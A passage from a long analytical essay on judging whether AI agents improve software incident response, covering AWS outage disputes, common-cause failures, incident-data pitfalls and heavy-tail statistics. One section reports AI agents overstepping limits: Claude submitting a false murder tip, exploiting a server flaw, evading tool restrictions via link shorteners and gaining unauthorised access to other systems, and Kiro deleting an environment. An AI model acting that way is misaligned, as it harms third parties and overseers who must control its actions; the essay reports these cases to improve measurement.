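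Teams can limit the damage by stopping the agent after one failed repair or by allowing it only actions that are easy to undo. But stopping the agent after one failure will sometimes prevent a second attempt that would have worked.

### Two outages at AWS

The best-known outage linked to an AI agent happened at AWS in December 2025. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Amazon's coding tool Kiro make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours.

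Amazon published a reply the next day. It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. Amazon also said that no customers had contacted it about the interruption, and that the report of a second AI-related outage at AWS was entirely false. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Amazon said that the region was one of its two in mainland China and that AI tools were involved only by coincidence.

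The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved and disputes that they were the cause. An agent can delete an environment only if someone has given it access, so both the access and the agent's decision to use it contributed. Neither account shows whether an engineer with the same access would have made the same choice. Amazon added mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that it saw a gap in the process.

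This interruption was not a severe failure by the standard of the running example. It lasted 13 hours, or 780 minutes, so it would have had to affect 92% of users to amount to 720 full-outage minutes. If it affected 1% of users, it amounted to 7.8. The case shows that an agent with too much access can cause a long interruption, but not that agents have made disasters more common.

Attribution was disputed again a few months later. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference to AI had been removed before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that that incident's cause was unrelated to AI. Outsiders can't tell whether someone removed an embarrassing fact or corrected a mistake. Either way, a count of "AI-caused" outages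 depends heavily on who labels them.

AWS had a much larger outage in October 2025, which it blamed on a bug in its automation software (Engadget, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*). AI did not cause that outage, but AWS's own account of it shows clearly how automation can produce a severe failure. DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Several copies of one program update the address records that other software uses to find DynamoDB. One copy ran late and replaced a newer set of records with an old set. Another copy was deleting old sets at the time and deleted the one that had just gone live. DynamoDB then had no address in the affected region, and the automation could not repair the empty record.

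Engineers had to restore it by hand. DynamoDB recovered in about three hours, but some services that relied on it were impaired for much of the day.

### Many services failing together

The October outage was severe because so many services depended on one database. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several things that look separate fail at once for the same reason.

A common cause can create severe failures without adding any downtime. For example, suppose a company has ten services, each used by a different tenth of its customers, and each service has one 12-hour outage over ten years. If the outages happen at different times, each counts as 72 full-outage minutes, well below the severe-failure threshold of 720. If a shared tool takes all ten services down together, they count as one failure of 720 full-outage minutes. The total harm and the MTTR are the same in both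 cases, but only the second includes a severe failure.

AI assistance can tie services together in two ways. The simpler one is an outage, when every team that depends on the same model loses the tool that responds first to incidents. If the model's outage has the same cause as their own, they lose it exactly when they need it. Palcuie's biography describes his job as fixing Claude without Claude when it goes down. AI tools have not been especially reliable. *Life comes at you fast*, another post on Hochstein's blog Surfing Complexity, reported that the availability of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had dropped to "one nine" (at least 90% but less than 99%) over 60 days, which means it was down for more than 14 hours in that time.

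AI assistance could also make rare failures worse when the tool is working, by making the same mistake everywhere. Ten engineers who see a misleading graph will probably come up with more than one explanation and argue about it, but ten copies of a model with the same instructions are much more likely to agree. As a small example, Claude repeatedly misread the cache graph in separate conversations. If agents with permission to act responded to a common fault by applying the same bad repair to hundreds of services, a minor problem could become a very large one within minutes.

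The accounts of AI operations discussed here include no documented outage of that second kind. Most companies already rely on one cloud provider and a handful of common software libraries, so one more shared dependency may add little risk. The risk also depends on what the tool does. If a read-only assistant fails, engineers go back to reading logs themselves, but if the failed tool is an agent that had been restarting a fragile service twice a day, the service fails too. A company can keep a second vendor's model in reserve, though two models with similar training may make some of the same mistakes.

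This mechanism would appear in the records as incidents that start close together across unrelated services, or that all last longer during an outage at the AI vendor. A team that studies its services one at a time will not see it, because each service's history can look ordinary even as the services' outages increasingly fall on the same days.

### When small failures stop happening

The least intuitive argument is that preventing small failures can lead to bigger ones. It has its clearest form in a model of power blackouts that Benjamin Carreras, Vickie Lynch, Ian Dobson and David Newman developed in the early 2000s. The model is a simplified grid of generators, customers and transmission lines, each line with a limit on the power it can carry. It runs day by day:

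1. Demand for electricity grows slightly, by a little under 2% a year, with random variation from place to place.
2. A few lines may fail at random.
3. The model works out how power flows through the remaining lines. It adjusts the generators to keep every line within its limit and cuts off customers only when it has no better option.
4. Any line loaded to its limit may now fail too. Its power moves to other lines, which may then reach their own limits, so the model repeats the calculation until no more lines fail.
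5. The amount of power cut off is the size of that day's blackout.
6. Engineers strengthen the lines that were overloaded during the blackout, and the next day begins.

Growing demand pushes the grid towards its limits, and upgrades after each blackout pull it back. Over many simulated years, these two pressures keep the grid near a critical point, where most faults stay small but some spread across almost the whole grid. The distribution of blackout sizes then has a power-law tail, as it also appears to in records of real North American blackouts.

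In *Blackout mitigation assessment in power transmission systems* (2003), the same four researchers tested ways to reduce blackouts in the model. One measure represented operators who are good at dealing with a few overloaded lines but can't cope with many. This prevented small blackouts but could make large ones more frequent. Engineers strengthen weak lines after a small blackout, so when there are fewer small blackouts, the grid runs with less margin until something overwhelms the operators. Other measures could make blackouts of all sizes rarer while leaving the proportion of large ones about the same.

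Something similar could happen in software operations. Palcuie explains that a service usually has a small on-call team because people who keep getting paged about a fault make it a priority to remove the cause. If AI clears the fault every night, nobody gets paged, and the incentive to remove the cause weakens. For example, if a program slowly uses up its memory, an agent can restart it whenever it slows down, and users will barely notice. But the leak remains, and as traffic grows the restarts come more often, until one busy day all the copies run out of memory faster than the agent can restart them.

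The analogy has serious limits. When a line in a power grid fails, physics forces its power onto other lines. Software services are connected only when they share traffic, data or infrastructure, and many faults have nothing to do with load. The model also assumes that engineers improve the grid mainly in response to blackouts, whereas software teams can find weak points through testing. Showing that incident sizes in software arise from the same balance of pressures would require direct evidence. A heavy tail alone isn't enough, because many other processes produce one.

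The argument applies to AI that clears symptoms without fixing their causes. An agent that finds the memory leak and writes the fix does what the engineers do in step 6, probably sooner. So the risk depends less on how many small failures AI handles than on whether their causes are fixed.

A team can check fairly easily whether agents are repeatedly clearing the same fault while the number of permanent fixes falls. That pattern is a reason to worry, even if the incident count is low. After a severe failure, the team should also look up how many times an agent had already dealt with a milder version of it. Both checks require a log of the faults that agents cleared before anyone declared an incident.

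### The case for agents as first responders

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that keeping people as first responders is the larger danger. Agents now write most code and teams release changes far faster, but a person still has to work out what broke. Tane wants agents to investigate every alert, fix what they can, and page an engineer only for something new, with the evidence already assembled. He is building a company, Polylane, on this idea.

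The strongest part of his argument concerns alerts. Because alerts can wake engineers, teams set them to go off only when something is clearly wrong. They ignore a response time that has crept up by 3%, or a queue that looks slightly unusual for a Tuesday. If an agent can investigate each of these at almost no cost, teams don't need to ignore them, and some are the first signs of a large failure.

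Acting early matters most for faults that spread. Suppose a bad configuration reaches 1% of users at first, and the share doubles every ten minutes. If someone stops it after an hour, it has reached 64% of users and done as much harm as about 9 minutes of full outage. If an agent stops it after 14 minutes, about how long the Kiro team's agent takes to investigate, it has reached less than 3% of users and done as much harm as about a quarter of a minute of full outage. Responding roughly four times faster makes the harm nearly 40 times smaller. The growth rate is invented, but when faults spread this way, faster response could reduce the harm from the largest incidents as well as the ordinary ones.

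Agents can also notice things a hurried person wouldn't. On New Year's Eve, Palcuie asked Claude about a rise in server errors. Claude found that the errors came from requests with exactly 22 images, and that about 200 accounts had started sending them at around the same time. It then found about 4,000 accounts created in the same window with the same email pattern, most of which had not yet sent anything, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported a bug and stopped there.

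In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer who built an agent to respond to problems in the company's build and test systems describes a quieter case. One night a colleague noticed that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. Claude traced the problem to a setting that someone had switched on that morning. The engineer would have expected finding and fixing it to take about an hour. Missing tests hurt users indirectly, by allowing the next faulty change to reach them. Both stories are successes that employees of Anthropic, which sells Claude, chose to tell, so they show what agents can do but don't establish how agents usually perform.

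AI might help most in the longest incidents, when people get tired and run out of ideas. An agent can check many explanations at once and reads the end of a long log as carefully as the start. In the running example, halving the length of only the ten longest incidents would save 37 full-outage minutes a year, nearly as much as halving the other ninety. Halving one 12-hour outage that affects every user would save 360 minutes, more than halving every ordinary incident would save in four years.

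How much of this is achievable depends on why the long incidents last so long. If engineers spend ten of the 12 hours looking for the cause, better diagnosis could eliminate most of the outage. If they find the cause in two hours and then wait ten for a database to be restored from a backup, even an instant diagnosis would save only two hours.

A randomized trial in medicine gives some support to Tane's view of who should be in charge. Sánchez reports that doctors who could consult GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, while doctors without it scored 74% and the model alone scored 92%. If incidents are similar, engineers who override a correct diagnosis are also prolonging outages. But the relevant facts in a written case have already been selected, and Palcuie criticizes benchmarks for AI in operations because nobody has done that selection in a real incident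 at 3 a.m.

If Tane is right, the records should show faults being caught sooner and when they are smaller, and fewer growing into severe failures. The number of recorded incidents may well go up, because agents will find small problems that nobody used to look for.

Tane and Hochstein both expect agents to fix most incidents, but they disagree about what an agent will do when it meets one it can't fix. Tane expects it to call an engineer, while Hochstein fears that it will keep trying. Tane suggests that teams start by giving an agent read-only access and their noisiest alert, the one everybody dismisses without reading, and spend two weeks counting how often an engineer reaches a conclusion the agent missed. This trial is sensible and easy to run, and it would teach a team a lot about false alarms. But it would show almost nothing about whether the agent stops when it should, because an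 alert that everybody safely ignores is very unlikely to test that.

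## Collecting incident data and knowing what is missing

Companies keep incident records so that they can repair services and tell customers what happened. Evaluating an AI tool also requires knowing what the tool did, how many users each incident affected, and which incidents were never recorded. Gaps in this data have a limited effect on a comparison if they stay the same from year to year. But if the gaps change when a team adopts AI, the tool can seem to help or hurt when only the record-keeping has changed.

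### The available sources

The most detailed source is a company's own incident tracker. *Assess and Summarize* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes Microsoft's. When monitoring software finds a fault, it opens an incident with the service's name, the time and a description, and engineers assign a severity from 0 (the worst) to 4. If the fault hits several services or customers, engineers may declare an outage. The study's dataset contains more than 6,000 outages from 18 systems between January 2020 and October 2022. Outsiders can seldom get data like this, and even teams within one company define an outage differently.

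Outsiders mostly depend on status pages, where a company posts updates during an incident. For example, Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026) lists five affected products and the time of each update, but not how many users had errors. A team whose AI tool runs on another company's model should save that company's status pages too, because they help show when the tool was unavailable.

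The VOID (Verica Open Incident Database) collects public incident reports, from social media posts to full postmortems. In March 2022 it held 1,856 reports from 610 organisations, going back to 2008 (Nash, 2022, *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*). Later that year it held almost 10,000 reports from 613 organisations (Nash, 2022, *Rethinking Reliability*), and the VOID's 2024 study of automation searched more than 10,000. The number of organisations barely changed in 2022, so the VOID must have added many more reports for each one, and the fivefold increase doesn't mean that software failed more often.

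Users' complaints can help check what providers publish. *Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures* (Cetin, 2023) compared three cloud providers' status pages from 2018 to 2020 with surges of complaints on Down Detector, a site where people report service problems.

| Provider | Failures found in users' complaints | Failures on the provider's status page |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 452 | 380 |
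| Microsoft Azure | 314 | 211 |
| Google Cloud | 42 | 442 |

Only 12 Google Cloud failures appeared in both lists. Part of the mismatch is harmless, since providers list each affected service separately and Google Cloud's customers may rarely use Down Detector. But AWS's status page listed no matching outage for October 2019, its second-highest month for complaints, although other sources reported an attack that flooded AWS with traffic.

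ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes incident data that include the number of users, the duration and the user-hours lost. A team could convert user-hours into full-outage minutes if it knew how many users the service had in total.

Some databases cover only incidents that involve AI. In the AI Incident Database, the entries for GitHub include a copyright dispute over its Copilot coding tool and a report that Microsoft Copilot could return content from code repositories that had been made private. Most entries have even less to do with operations. When MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classified the database, the most common purpose of the AI systems involved was making deepfake videos, and 51% of incidents were intentional. The OECD's mostly automated tracker was adding about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to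 AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

| Source | Duration | Users affected | Whether AI was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tracker | Several timestamps | Engineers mark whether the number is large | No field described, though logs of actions may show it |
| Status pages | Times of updates | Usually products, not people | Only if the company mentions it |
| The VOID | If the original report gives it | Tags for the type of impact | No field; researchers have to search the text |
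| Down Detector | Under 24 hours | Number of complaints | No |
| ENISA's data | Yes | Yes | No field among those for statistics |
| AI incident databases | Not time to repair | Sometimes | Always |

AI incident databases leave out every failure that didn't involve AI, and they don't count the services that used AI without trouble, so nobody can use them to calculate whether AI makes failures more likely. To calculate that, a team needs its own records and needs to know how those records can be wrong.

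### When an incident starts and ends

Nash describes duration as "fuzzy on both ends". One company in the VOID had a very high average duration for a quarter because it had posted a 116-hour update to some logs as an incident.

Microsoft's tracker records separate times for the stages of an outage. In an example that Jin and colleagues reproduce, an email service began failing at 14:20, Microsoft declared an outage at 14:28, and engineers started work at 14:29. Measuring the length of this outage from its declaration would leave out the first eight minutes.

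AI assistance can change how much of an outage the recorded duration misses. Suppose a fault begins at 14:00, an engineer declares an incident at 14:30, and service returns at 15:00. The recorded duration is 30 minutes. If an AI tool leads the engineer to declare the incident at 14:05, service might return at 14:50. Users then lose 50 minutes of service instead of 60, but the recorded duration rises from 30 minutes to 45. The bias reverses if an AI agent investigates for 15 minutes before declaring an incident, because the record omits that time.

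The end time of an incident is just as flexible. During the Haiku 4.5 errors, Anthropic posted its first notice at 14:06, announced a fix at 14:57 and marked the incident resolved at 15:59. Measured from the first notice, the incident lasted 51 minutes if it ended with the fix and 113 if it ended when marked resolved. The errors probably began before that notice. If a team switched from the later end point to the earlier one in the month it adopted an AI tool, an incident like this would appear 55% shorter.

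The most reliable start time for an incident is when users' requests began to fail, and the most reliable end time is when they stopped failing. A team can usually find both times in its traffic data afterwards, and it should apply the same rule to incidents from before and after it adopted the AI tool.

### Outages between checks

Monitoring software often checks a service at fixed intervals, so it can miss an outage that begins and ends between two checks. *A note on "The Need for End-to-End Evaluation of Cloud Availability"* (Naldi, 2014) calculates how often this happens, in response to a study that checked cloud services every 10 or 11 minutes.

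Let T be the time between checks and L the length of an outage, with L shorter than T. The outage is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks. It goes unseen only if it begins early enough to end before the next check, which means within the first T − L minutes. So

P(unseen) = (T − L) / T = 1 − L/T

A monitor that checks every 10 minutes misses 90% of one-minute outages and half of five-minute ones. It catches every outage that lasts 10 minutes or more.

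This can disguise what an AI tool does. Suppose a service has 60 outages a year, each lasting 8 minutes, and AI cuts them all to 4 minutes. Whenever the monitor detects an outage of either length, it records one failed check and 10 minutes of downtime.

| | What happened | What the monitor records, on average | Total downtime, actual and recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60 outages of 8 minutes | 48 outages of 10 minutes | 480 minutes |
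| With AI | 60 outages of 4 minutes | 24 outages of 10 minutes | 240 minutes |

AI halved the length of every outage and prevented none, but these records show half as many outages and no change in MTTR. The recorded total downtime is still correct, because the extra time the monitor records for the outages it catches equals the length of the ones it misses.

Retries also hide short outages. The study that Naldi criticises allowed up to nine attempts before counting a failure, to filter out brief faults in the network between the monitor and the cloud. This also filters out brief faults in the cloud itself.

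A monitor that checks every ten minutes can't miss a 12-hour failure, so polling mainly distorts estimates of how much AI helps with short incidents. In the running example of a service with 100 incidents a year, the monitor would miss about 2 incidents without AI and 6 or 7 if AI halved every duration.

### Incidents that are still open

If an incident is still open when a team exports its data, the team knows only how long it has lasted so far. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Longer incidents are more likely to be open at any given moment, so a team that drops open incidents will mostly lose long ones. Jin and colleagues kept only outages that engineers had marked as mitigated or resolved, which was sensible for a study of finished summaries but would be a serious mistake in a study of severe failures.

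In the earlier set of ten incidents, one lasts 730 minutes and MTTR is 100 minutes. Suppose the team exports its data when that incident has been running for 300 minutes and the other nine are over. MTTR is 30 minutes if the team drops the open incident, and 57 minutes if it treats the incident as finished. The accurate entry is "at least 300 minutes", which can be handled with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

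This error usually favours AI, because the period with AI tends to be more recent and incidents from the older period have had more time to close.

The way durations are measured can also cut them short, even when every incident in the data appears to have ended. Each Down Detector page in Cetin's data covers a little under 24 hours, and Cetin counted a failure as continuing while complaints stayed above the page's 75th percentile. Only a quarter of the readings can be above that level, so no failure could be measured as lasting more than about six hours. The longest in the results lasted six hours, while the providers' own pages included failures of more than a week.

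### Failures that come to light late

Some failures are discovered only long after they end. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form there as if it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them, and then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), they criticised the company for taking two months to report it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates the notification to 7 October, which makes the delay 81 days.

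Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes Claude submitting a sensitive form, running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact, and these cases were not outages. But an agent in operations could also take an action it shouldn't without raising any service's error rate, and alarms based on error rates would not detect it.

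Even a deliberate search can miss cases. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts and that a fourth incident, from January, surfaced only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

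Because of delays like these, the most recent months in a set of records look better than they will a year later. A team can correct for this by giving every period the same time for discovery. For example, it could count only incidents discovered within six months of happening, and leave out the latest six months. It should also search equally hard for incidents from before and after the agent replaced people. Human engineers' typed commands don't get a scan of 481 million records, so a thorough search of an agent's logs can make the agent look worse than the people it replaced.

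### Changes in what gets counted

AI can change the incident count by reorganising the records. Jin and colleagues built Oasis, a Microsoft system that links related incidents to a single outage and uses a language model to summarise them. The average outage in their study had 9.36 related incidents. If the 730-minute outage in the set of ten had produced nine separate records, each open until the outage ended, MTTR would be 380 minutes. Linking them into one record would cut MTTR to 100 minutes, a 74% improvement with no change for users.

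An agent that fixes easy faults without opening a record lowers the incident count but raises MTTR, another case of the composition effect. An agent that opens a record for every small oddity raises the count and lowers MTTR. A team can detect either change by counting failed user requests separately from declared incidents. If declared incidents covered 90% of failed requests before AI and only 60% afterwards, the records have become less complete, and a drop in the incident count is weak evidence that failures fell.

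Severity labels can shift too. If a company raises the threshold for its top severity level in the year it buys an AI tool, severe failures will seem to become rarer. Labels can also shift when AI assigns them. The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to classify incidents, and a change of model could change the severity assigned to past cases. A team should instead calculate severity from duration and the number of users affected, and recalculate it for old incidents whenever the rule changes.

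Severity labels from different companies are especially hard to compare. Nash found no correlation between duration and severity in roughly 7,000 incidents, apart from a very small effect at two companies. Longer incidents may be no worse than short ones, but most of these severities came from status pages, and differences in how companies use the same label could easily hide a real connection.

### What companies choose to publish

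Public reports over-represent failures that customers noticed. The VOID contains few near misses, which InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations* describes as incidents that had no noticeable effect on customers but still needed someone to step in. Near misses are harder to detect, often don't trigger a company's formal incident process, and can make the company look bad if published. Public collections therefore exaggerate the proportion of faults that become serious, although they also include many short incidents. In the VOID's 2021 data, 53% of incidents ended within two hours, as seen from outside the company.

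Publication could bias the count of AI-related failures in either direction. An outage involving AI makes a better news story, but companies may prefer to leave AI out of their explanations. A rise in published cases could reflect more failures, wider use of AI or more attention.

### The minimum record

A team can avoid most of these problems by keeping a short standard record of every incident, including faults that an agent fixes before anyone declares an incident. Here is an invented entry for the service in the running example.

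| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Start of impact: users' requests begin to fail | 02:10 |
| Detection: first alarm | 02:14 |
| Declaration: someone opens an incident | 02:31 |
| Mitigation: requests succeed again | 03:20 |
| Repair: engineers remove the cause | 11:00 |
| Share of users affected | 1% until 02:22, 4% until 02:40, 1% until 03:20 |
| Severity, by a fixed rule | 1.24 full-outage minutes, so not severe (the threshold is 720) |
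| Each AI action and its permission | 02:16, searched logs (read-only); 02:22, rolled back a release (no approval needed) |
| Human takeover | 02:31, because errors had risen |
| Reversals | 02:40, engineer undid the agent's rollback |

Because the share of users affected changed twice, the harm has three parts:

12 × 0.01 + 18 × 0.04 + 40 × 0.01 = 1.24 full-outage minutes

If the share had stayed at 1% for all 70 minutes, the harm would have been 0.70 full-outage minutes. The agent's rollback therefore added about 0.54 full-outage minutes, assuming the incident would have lasted as long without it. An MTTR calculation would include only the incident's 70-minute duration, which equals the service's median, so it would not show that the agent had made things worse.

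Each entry also needs the date someone discovered the incident, the version of the AI model, and a mark on any duration so far known only as a minimum. If AI played no part, the entry should include that fact and whether the tool was unavailable, switched off or ignored, because a blank could mean any of these or that somebody forgot to fill it in.

Software can log the times and the agent's actions automatically, so engineers would mostly have to add the reasons for a takeover or reversal. The team should start keeping these records well before it adopts the AI tool. Otherwise it will have to reconstruct the period without AI from old tickets, which often omit how many users were affected and when the failure began.

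## Finding the shape of the tail

Once a team has durations it trusts, it can look at how they are distributed, especially the longest ones. The shape of this tail determines how much MTTR can vary by chance and how large a failure to expect once a decade or once a century. The main candidates are the lognormal and power-law distributions. A team can seldom tell from one service's records which is right, but fitting both shows how much a conclusion depends on the choice.

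### Plotting the long incidents

The first step is to plot each incident's duration against the share of incidents that lasted at least that long. In a list of 100 incidents, that share is 1% for the longest, 2% for the second longest, and so on. Both axes should be logarithmic, so that equal distances represent equal ratios.

On these axes a power law is a straight line. Taking logarithms of the formula P(X > x) = (m / x)^α gives

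ln P(X > x) = α ln m − α ln x

so the line falls with a slope of α, the tail index. An exponential plunges. A lognormal bends downward gradually, and this makes it hard to recognise. In the running example, where the median is 70 minutes and the standard deviation on the log scale is 1.25, the curve's slope steepens from 1.4 at the longest tenth of incidents to 2.1 at the longest hundredth. But a year of data puts only ten points in that region, and ten points scattered around a gentle curve look much like ten points scattered around a line.

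### The Hill estimator

The standard way to estimate α is the Hill estimator, which the statistician Bruce Hill published in 1975. Choose a threshold u. For each of the k incidents that lasted longer than u, divide its duration by u and take the logarithm. Then

α̂ = k ÷ [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(xₖ/u)]

This is the value of α that makes the observed durations most probable if they follow a power law above u. Its standard error is roughly α̂/√k.

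Suppose that in one year of the running example, five incidents last more than 9 hours: 10, 11, 13, 18 and 29 hours.

0.105 + 0.201 + 0.368 + 0.693 + 1.170 = 2.537

α̂ = 5 ÷ 2.537 = 1.97

The standard error is 0.88, so a rough 95% range runs from 0.2 to 3.7. The mean duration is infinite at the bottom of that range, while both the mean and the variance are finite at the top. The estimate also depends heavily on the longest incident. If that incident had lasted 58 hours instead of 29, α̂ would be 1.55. If it were still open after 29 hours, the team should keep its logarithm in the sum but count only the four finished incidents in k, which gives 1.58.

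Some papers report the tail index α as the exponent, and others report the exponent of the probability density, which equals α + 1. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reports the density exponent. A reported exponent of 1.8 can therefore mean a tail index of 1.8, where the mean is finite, or 0.8, where it is infinite.

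### Choosing a threshold

A low threshold lets in ordinary incidents that may not follow a power law at all, and a high one leaves almost nothing to fit. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out what has become the usual procedure. Try each observed duration as the threshold, fit α to the incidents above it, and find the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data:

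D = the maximum of |S(x) − P(x)| for x above the threshold

S(x) is the observed share of those incidents lasting up to x, and P(x) is the share that the fitted power law predicts. D is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, and the chosen threshold is the one that minimizes it.

Hartmann and colleagues used this method on failures of power-grid components, but they also split the data at 24 hours on the advice of maintenance experts. Crews can fix most faults within hours, while major ones tend to need equipment or specialists that are scarce on site. A software team may have a similar boundary, such as the point where a rollback fails and someone has to restore data from a backup.

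However the team picks the threshold, it should also report α̂ at several others. As the threshold rises, the estimates stay roughly constant if the tail is a true power law but keep climbing if the distribution is lognormal. The table gives the values the Hill estimator would approach with unlimited data from the running example, which is lognormal by construction.

| Threshold | Share of incidents above it | Hill estimate of α |
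|---|---|---|
| 70 minutes | 50% | 1.00 |
| 3.3 hours | 20% | 1.43 |
| 5.8 hours | 10% | 1.69 |
| 9.1 hours | 5% | 1.91 |
| 21 hours | 1% | 2.36 |

A team that looked only at the 5.8-hour threshold would report a power law with infinite variance, although the variance here is finite. The estimate rises at higher thresholds, which shows that the distribution is lognormal. But the team would need about 60 incidents longer than 21 hours to be fairly sure that the estimate had risen from 1.69 to 2.36, and this service would take 60 years to produce that many.

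When the team compares periods with and without AI, the threshold should be a fixed duration, such as six hours, rather than a percentage, such as the longest 10%. If AI removes many short incidents, the longest 10% becomes a different and harder set. The team also needs the number of incidents per year above the threshold, because α describes only their relative lengths. If an AI tool doubled the number of these incidents without changing their relative lengths, α would stay the same.

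### Comparing the fits

A good-looking power law may still fit worse than a lognormal, so the next step compares the two on the same incidents. For each incident above the threshold, the team calculates how probable each fitted distribution makes its duration, takes the logarithm of the ratio, and adds up the results:

R = Σ ln[p_lognormal(xᵢ) ÷ p_power law(xᵢ)]

A positive R favours the lognormal, and a negative R favours the power law. For a fair comparison, the team needs to fit both distributions only to the incidents above the threshold. Otherwise the lognormal also has to match the short incidents, which puts it at a disadvantage.

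R can differ from zero by chance, so Clauset, Shalizi and Newman divide it by its standard error and calculate a p-value, using a test devised by the economist Quang Vuong. A large p-value means the data aren't enough to tell which candidate fits better. A small one means that one candidate does fit better, though both may fit badly.

To check whether the power law is plausible, they generate many artificial datasets from it, fit each in the same way, and count how often the distance D is larger for the artificial data than for the real data. They reject the power law if that happens in 10% of cases or fewer. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), powerlaw, a widely used software package for these fits, omits this check, and its developer recommends comparing the power law with alternatives such as the exponential. For incident data, the comparison with the lognormal is more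 informative, because nearly any heavy-tailed distribution will fit better than the exponential.

The test is also weak at the scale of one company. In the running example, the power law is false. If the threshold is set so that the longest tenth of incidents fall above it, a team would need roughly 500 incidents above the threshold for an even chance of rejecting the power law. That means about 5,000 incidents in all, or 50 years of data.

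### What the records look like

In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), Štěpán Davidovič of Google examined incident durations from three companies, which he called A (798 incidents), B (350) and C (2,186). According to Nash, the data came from Google and from other companies' status pages. All three sets had many short incidents and a long tail.

Nash found the same lopsided shape at company after company in the VOID, but many distributions are lopsided. According to Benninghoff, the VOID's 2022 report found that durations looked lognormal at some organisations but not others. He suspects that the exceptions mix different kinds of incidents, but says the VOID's data don't give enough context to check.

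A few incidents can dominate even a fairly large sample. In a bachelor's thesis, *Linking Software Changes to Incident Reports*, Bunschoten (2025) sorted Google's public incident reports by whether Google had detected the underlying problem early or late. The late group had a mean repair time of 24.5 hours, which fell to 11.7 hours without one incident that lasted 1,063 hours (44 days). These figures imply that the group had about 82 incidents and that this one accounted for more than half of the total repair time.

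The early group's mean was 27.8 hours, or 25.1 without its longest incident. Dropping one incident from each group widened the gap between them from about 3 hours to 13. Bunschoten notes that studies of incident times commonly remove the highest outlier. In a study of severe failures, this would exclude the kind of incident the study is meant to measure.

Filtering can change the tail before any fitting starts. In *Fun with incident data and statistical process control*, Hochstein (2025) analysed 591 Cloudflare incidents from 2025 after excluding maintenance, incidents whose duration he couldn't extract automatically, and everything related to billing. The billing problems included the four longest incidents in Cloudflare's history, at 223, 58, 57 and 22 days. Excluding them is reasonable if the question is about outages, but another careful analyst could keep them and find a much heavier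 tail.

The longest incident left in Hochstein's data lasted about 18 days, but Cloudflare had classed it as minor. The longest critical incident lasted about 7 hours and 40 minutes. The longest incidents and the most harmful ones are evidently not the same, so a team should repeat the whole procedure using minutes of full outage.

Hochstein put the Cloudflare durations on a control chart, a manufacturing tool that marks values unusually far from the average. Several incidents lay above the upper limit, and he concluded that the process is fundamentally unpredictable and MTTR useless. The chart isn't enough to establish that. In the running example, the process never changes, yet about 1.5% of incidents last more than three standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.13% under a bell curve. At that rate, a sample of 591 would contain about nine such incidents. A stable heavy-tailed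 process therefore produces points above the limit, so they don't show that the process changed or that the tail is a power law.

### Evidence from power cuts

Electric utilities have recorded far more failures than most software companies. *Exploratory analysis of high-resolution power interruption data reveals spatial and temporal heterogeneity* (2019) found that interruption durations were approximately lognormal, with a typical length of 95 minutes and a log standard deviation of about 1.1. The lognormal fit better overall than the other distributions tried. It fit poorly for interruptions under 30 minutes, which were measured badly, but those don't affect the tail.

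Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Typical models of the distribution system restoration process*, studied 6 to 11 years of outages at four American utilities. They grouped outages that overlapped in time into events and measured each event's duration from the first restoration to the last. The durations had power-law tails, with slopes (tail indices) of 1.58, 1.60, 1.89 and 1.90 above cutoffs between 280 and 429 minutes, which they chose with Clauset's method. Because these indices are between 1 and 2, the mean duration would be finite and the variance infinite if the power law continued without limit.

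The two studies may not conflict, because a storm that brings down fifty lines is one event but many interruptions. Ahmad and Dobson also explain the power-law tail they observed as the result of mixing lognormals. In their model, events with a given number of outages have lognormal durations, and larger events tend to take longer, so combining small and large events in one dataset produces a heavy tail. A software team could get a heavy tail the same way by pooling quick restarts with database recoveries, much as Benninghoff suspects.

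A slope between 1.6 and 1.9 is weak evidence of a power law, because a lognormal can produce similar values. The running example is lognormal, and the Hill estimator applied to it at the four utilities' cutoffs gives values from 1.59 to 1.79. The agreement is partly luck, since the example has nothing to do with power lines.

### Two views of incident durations

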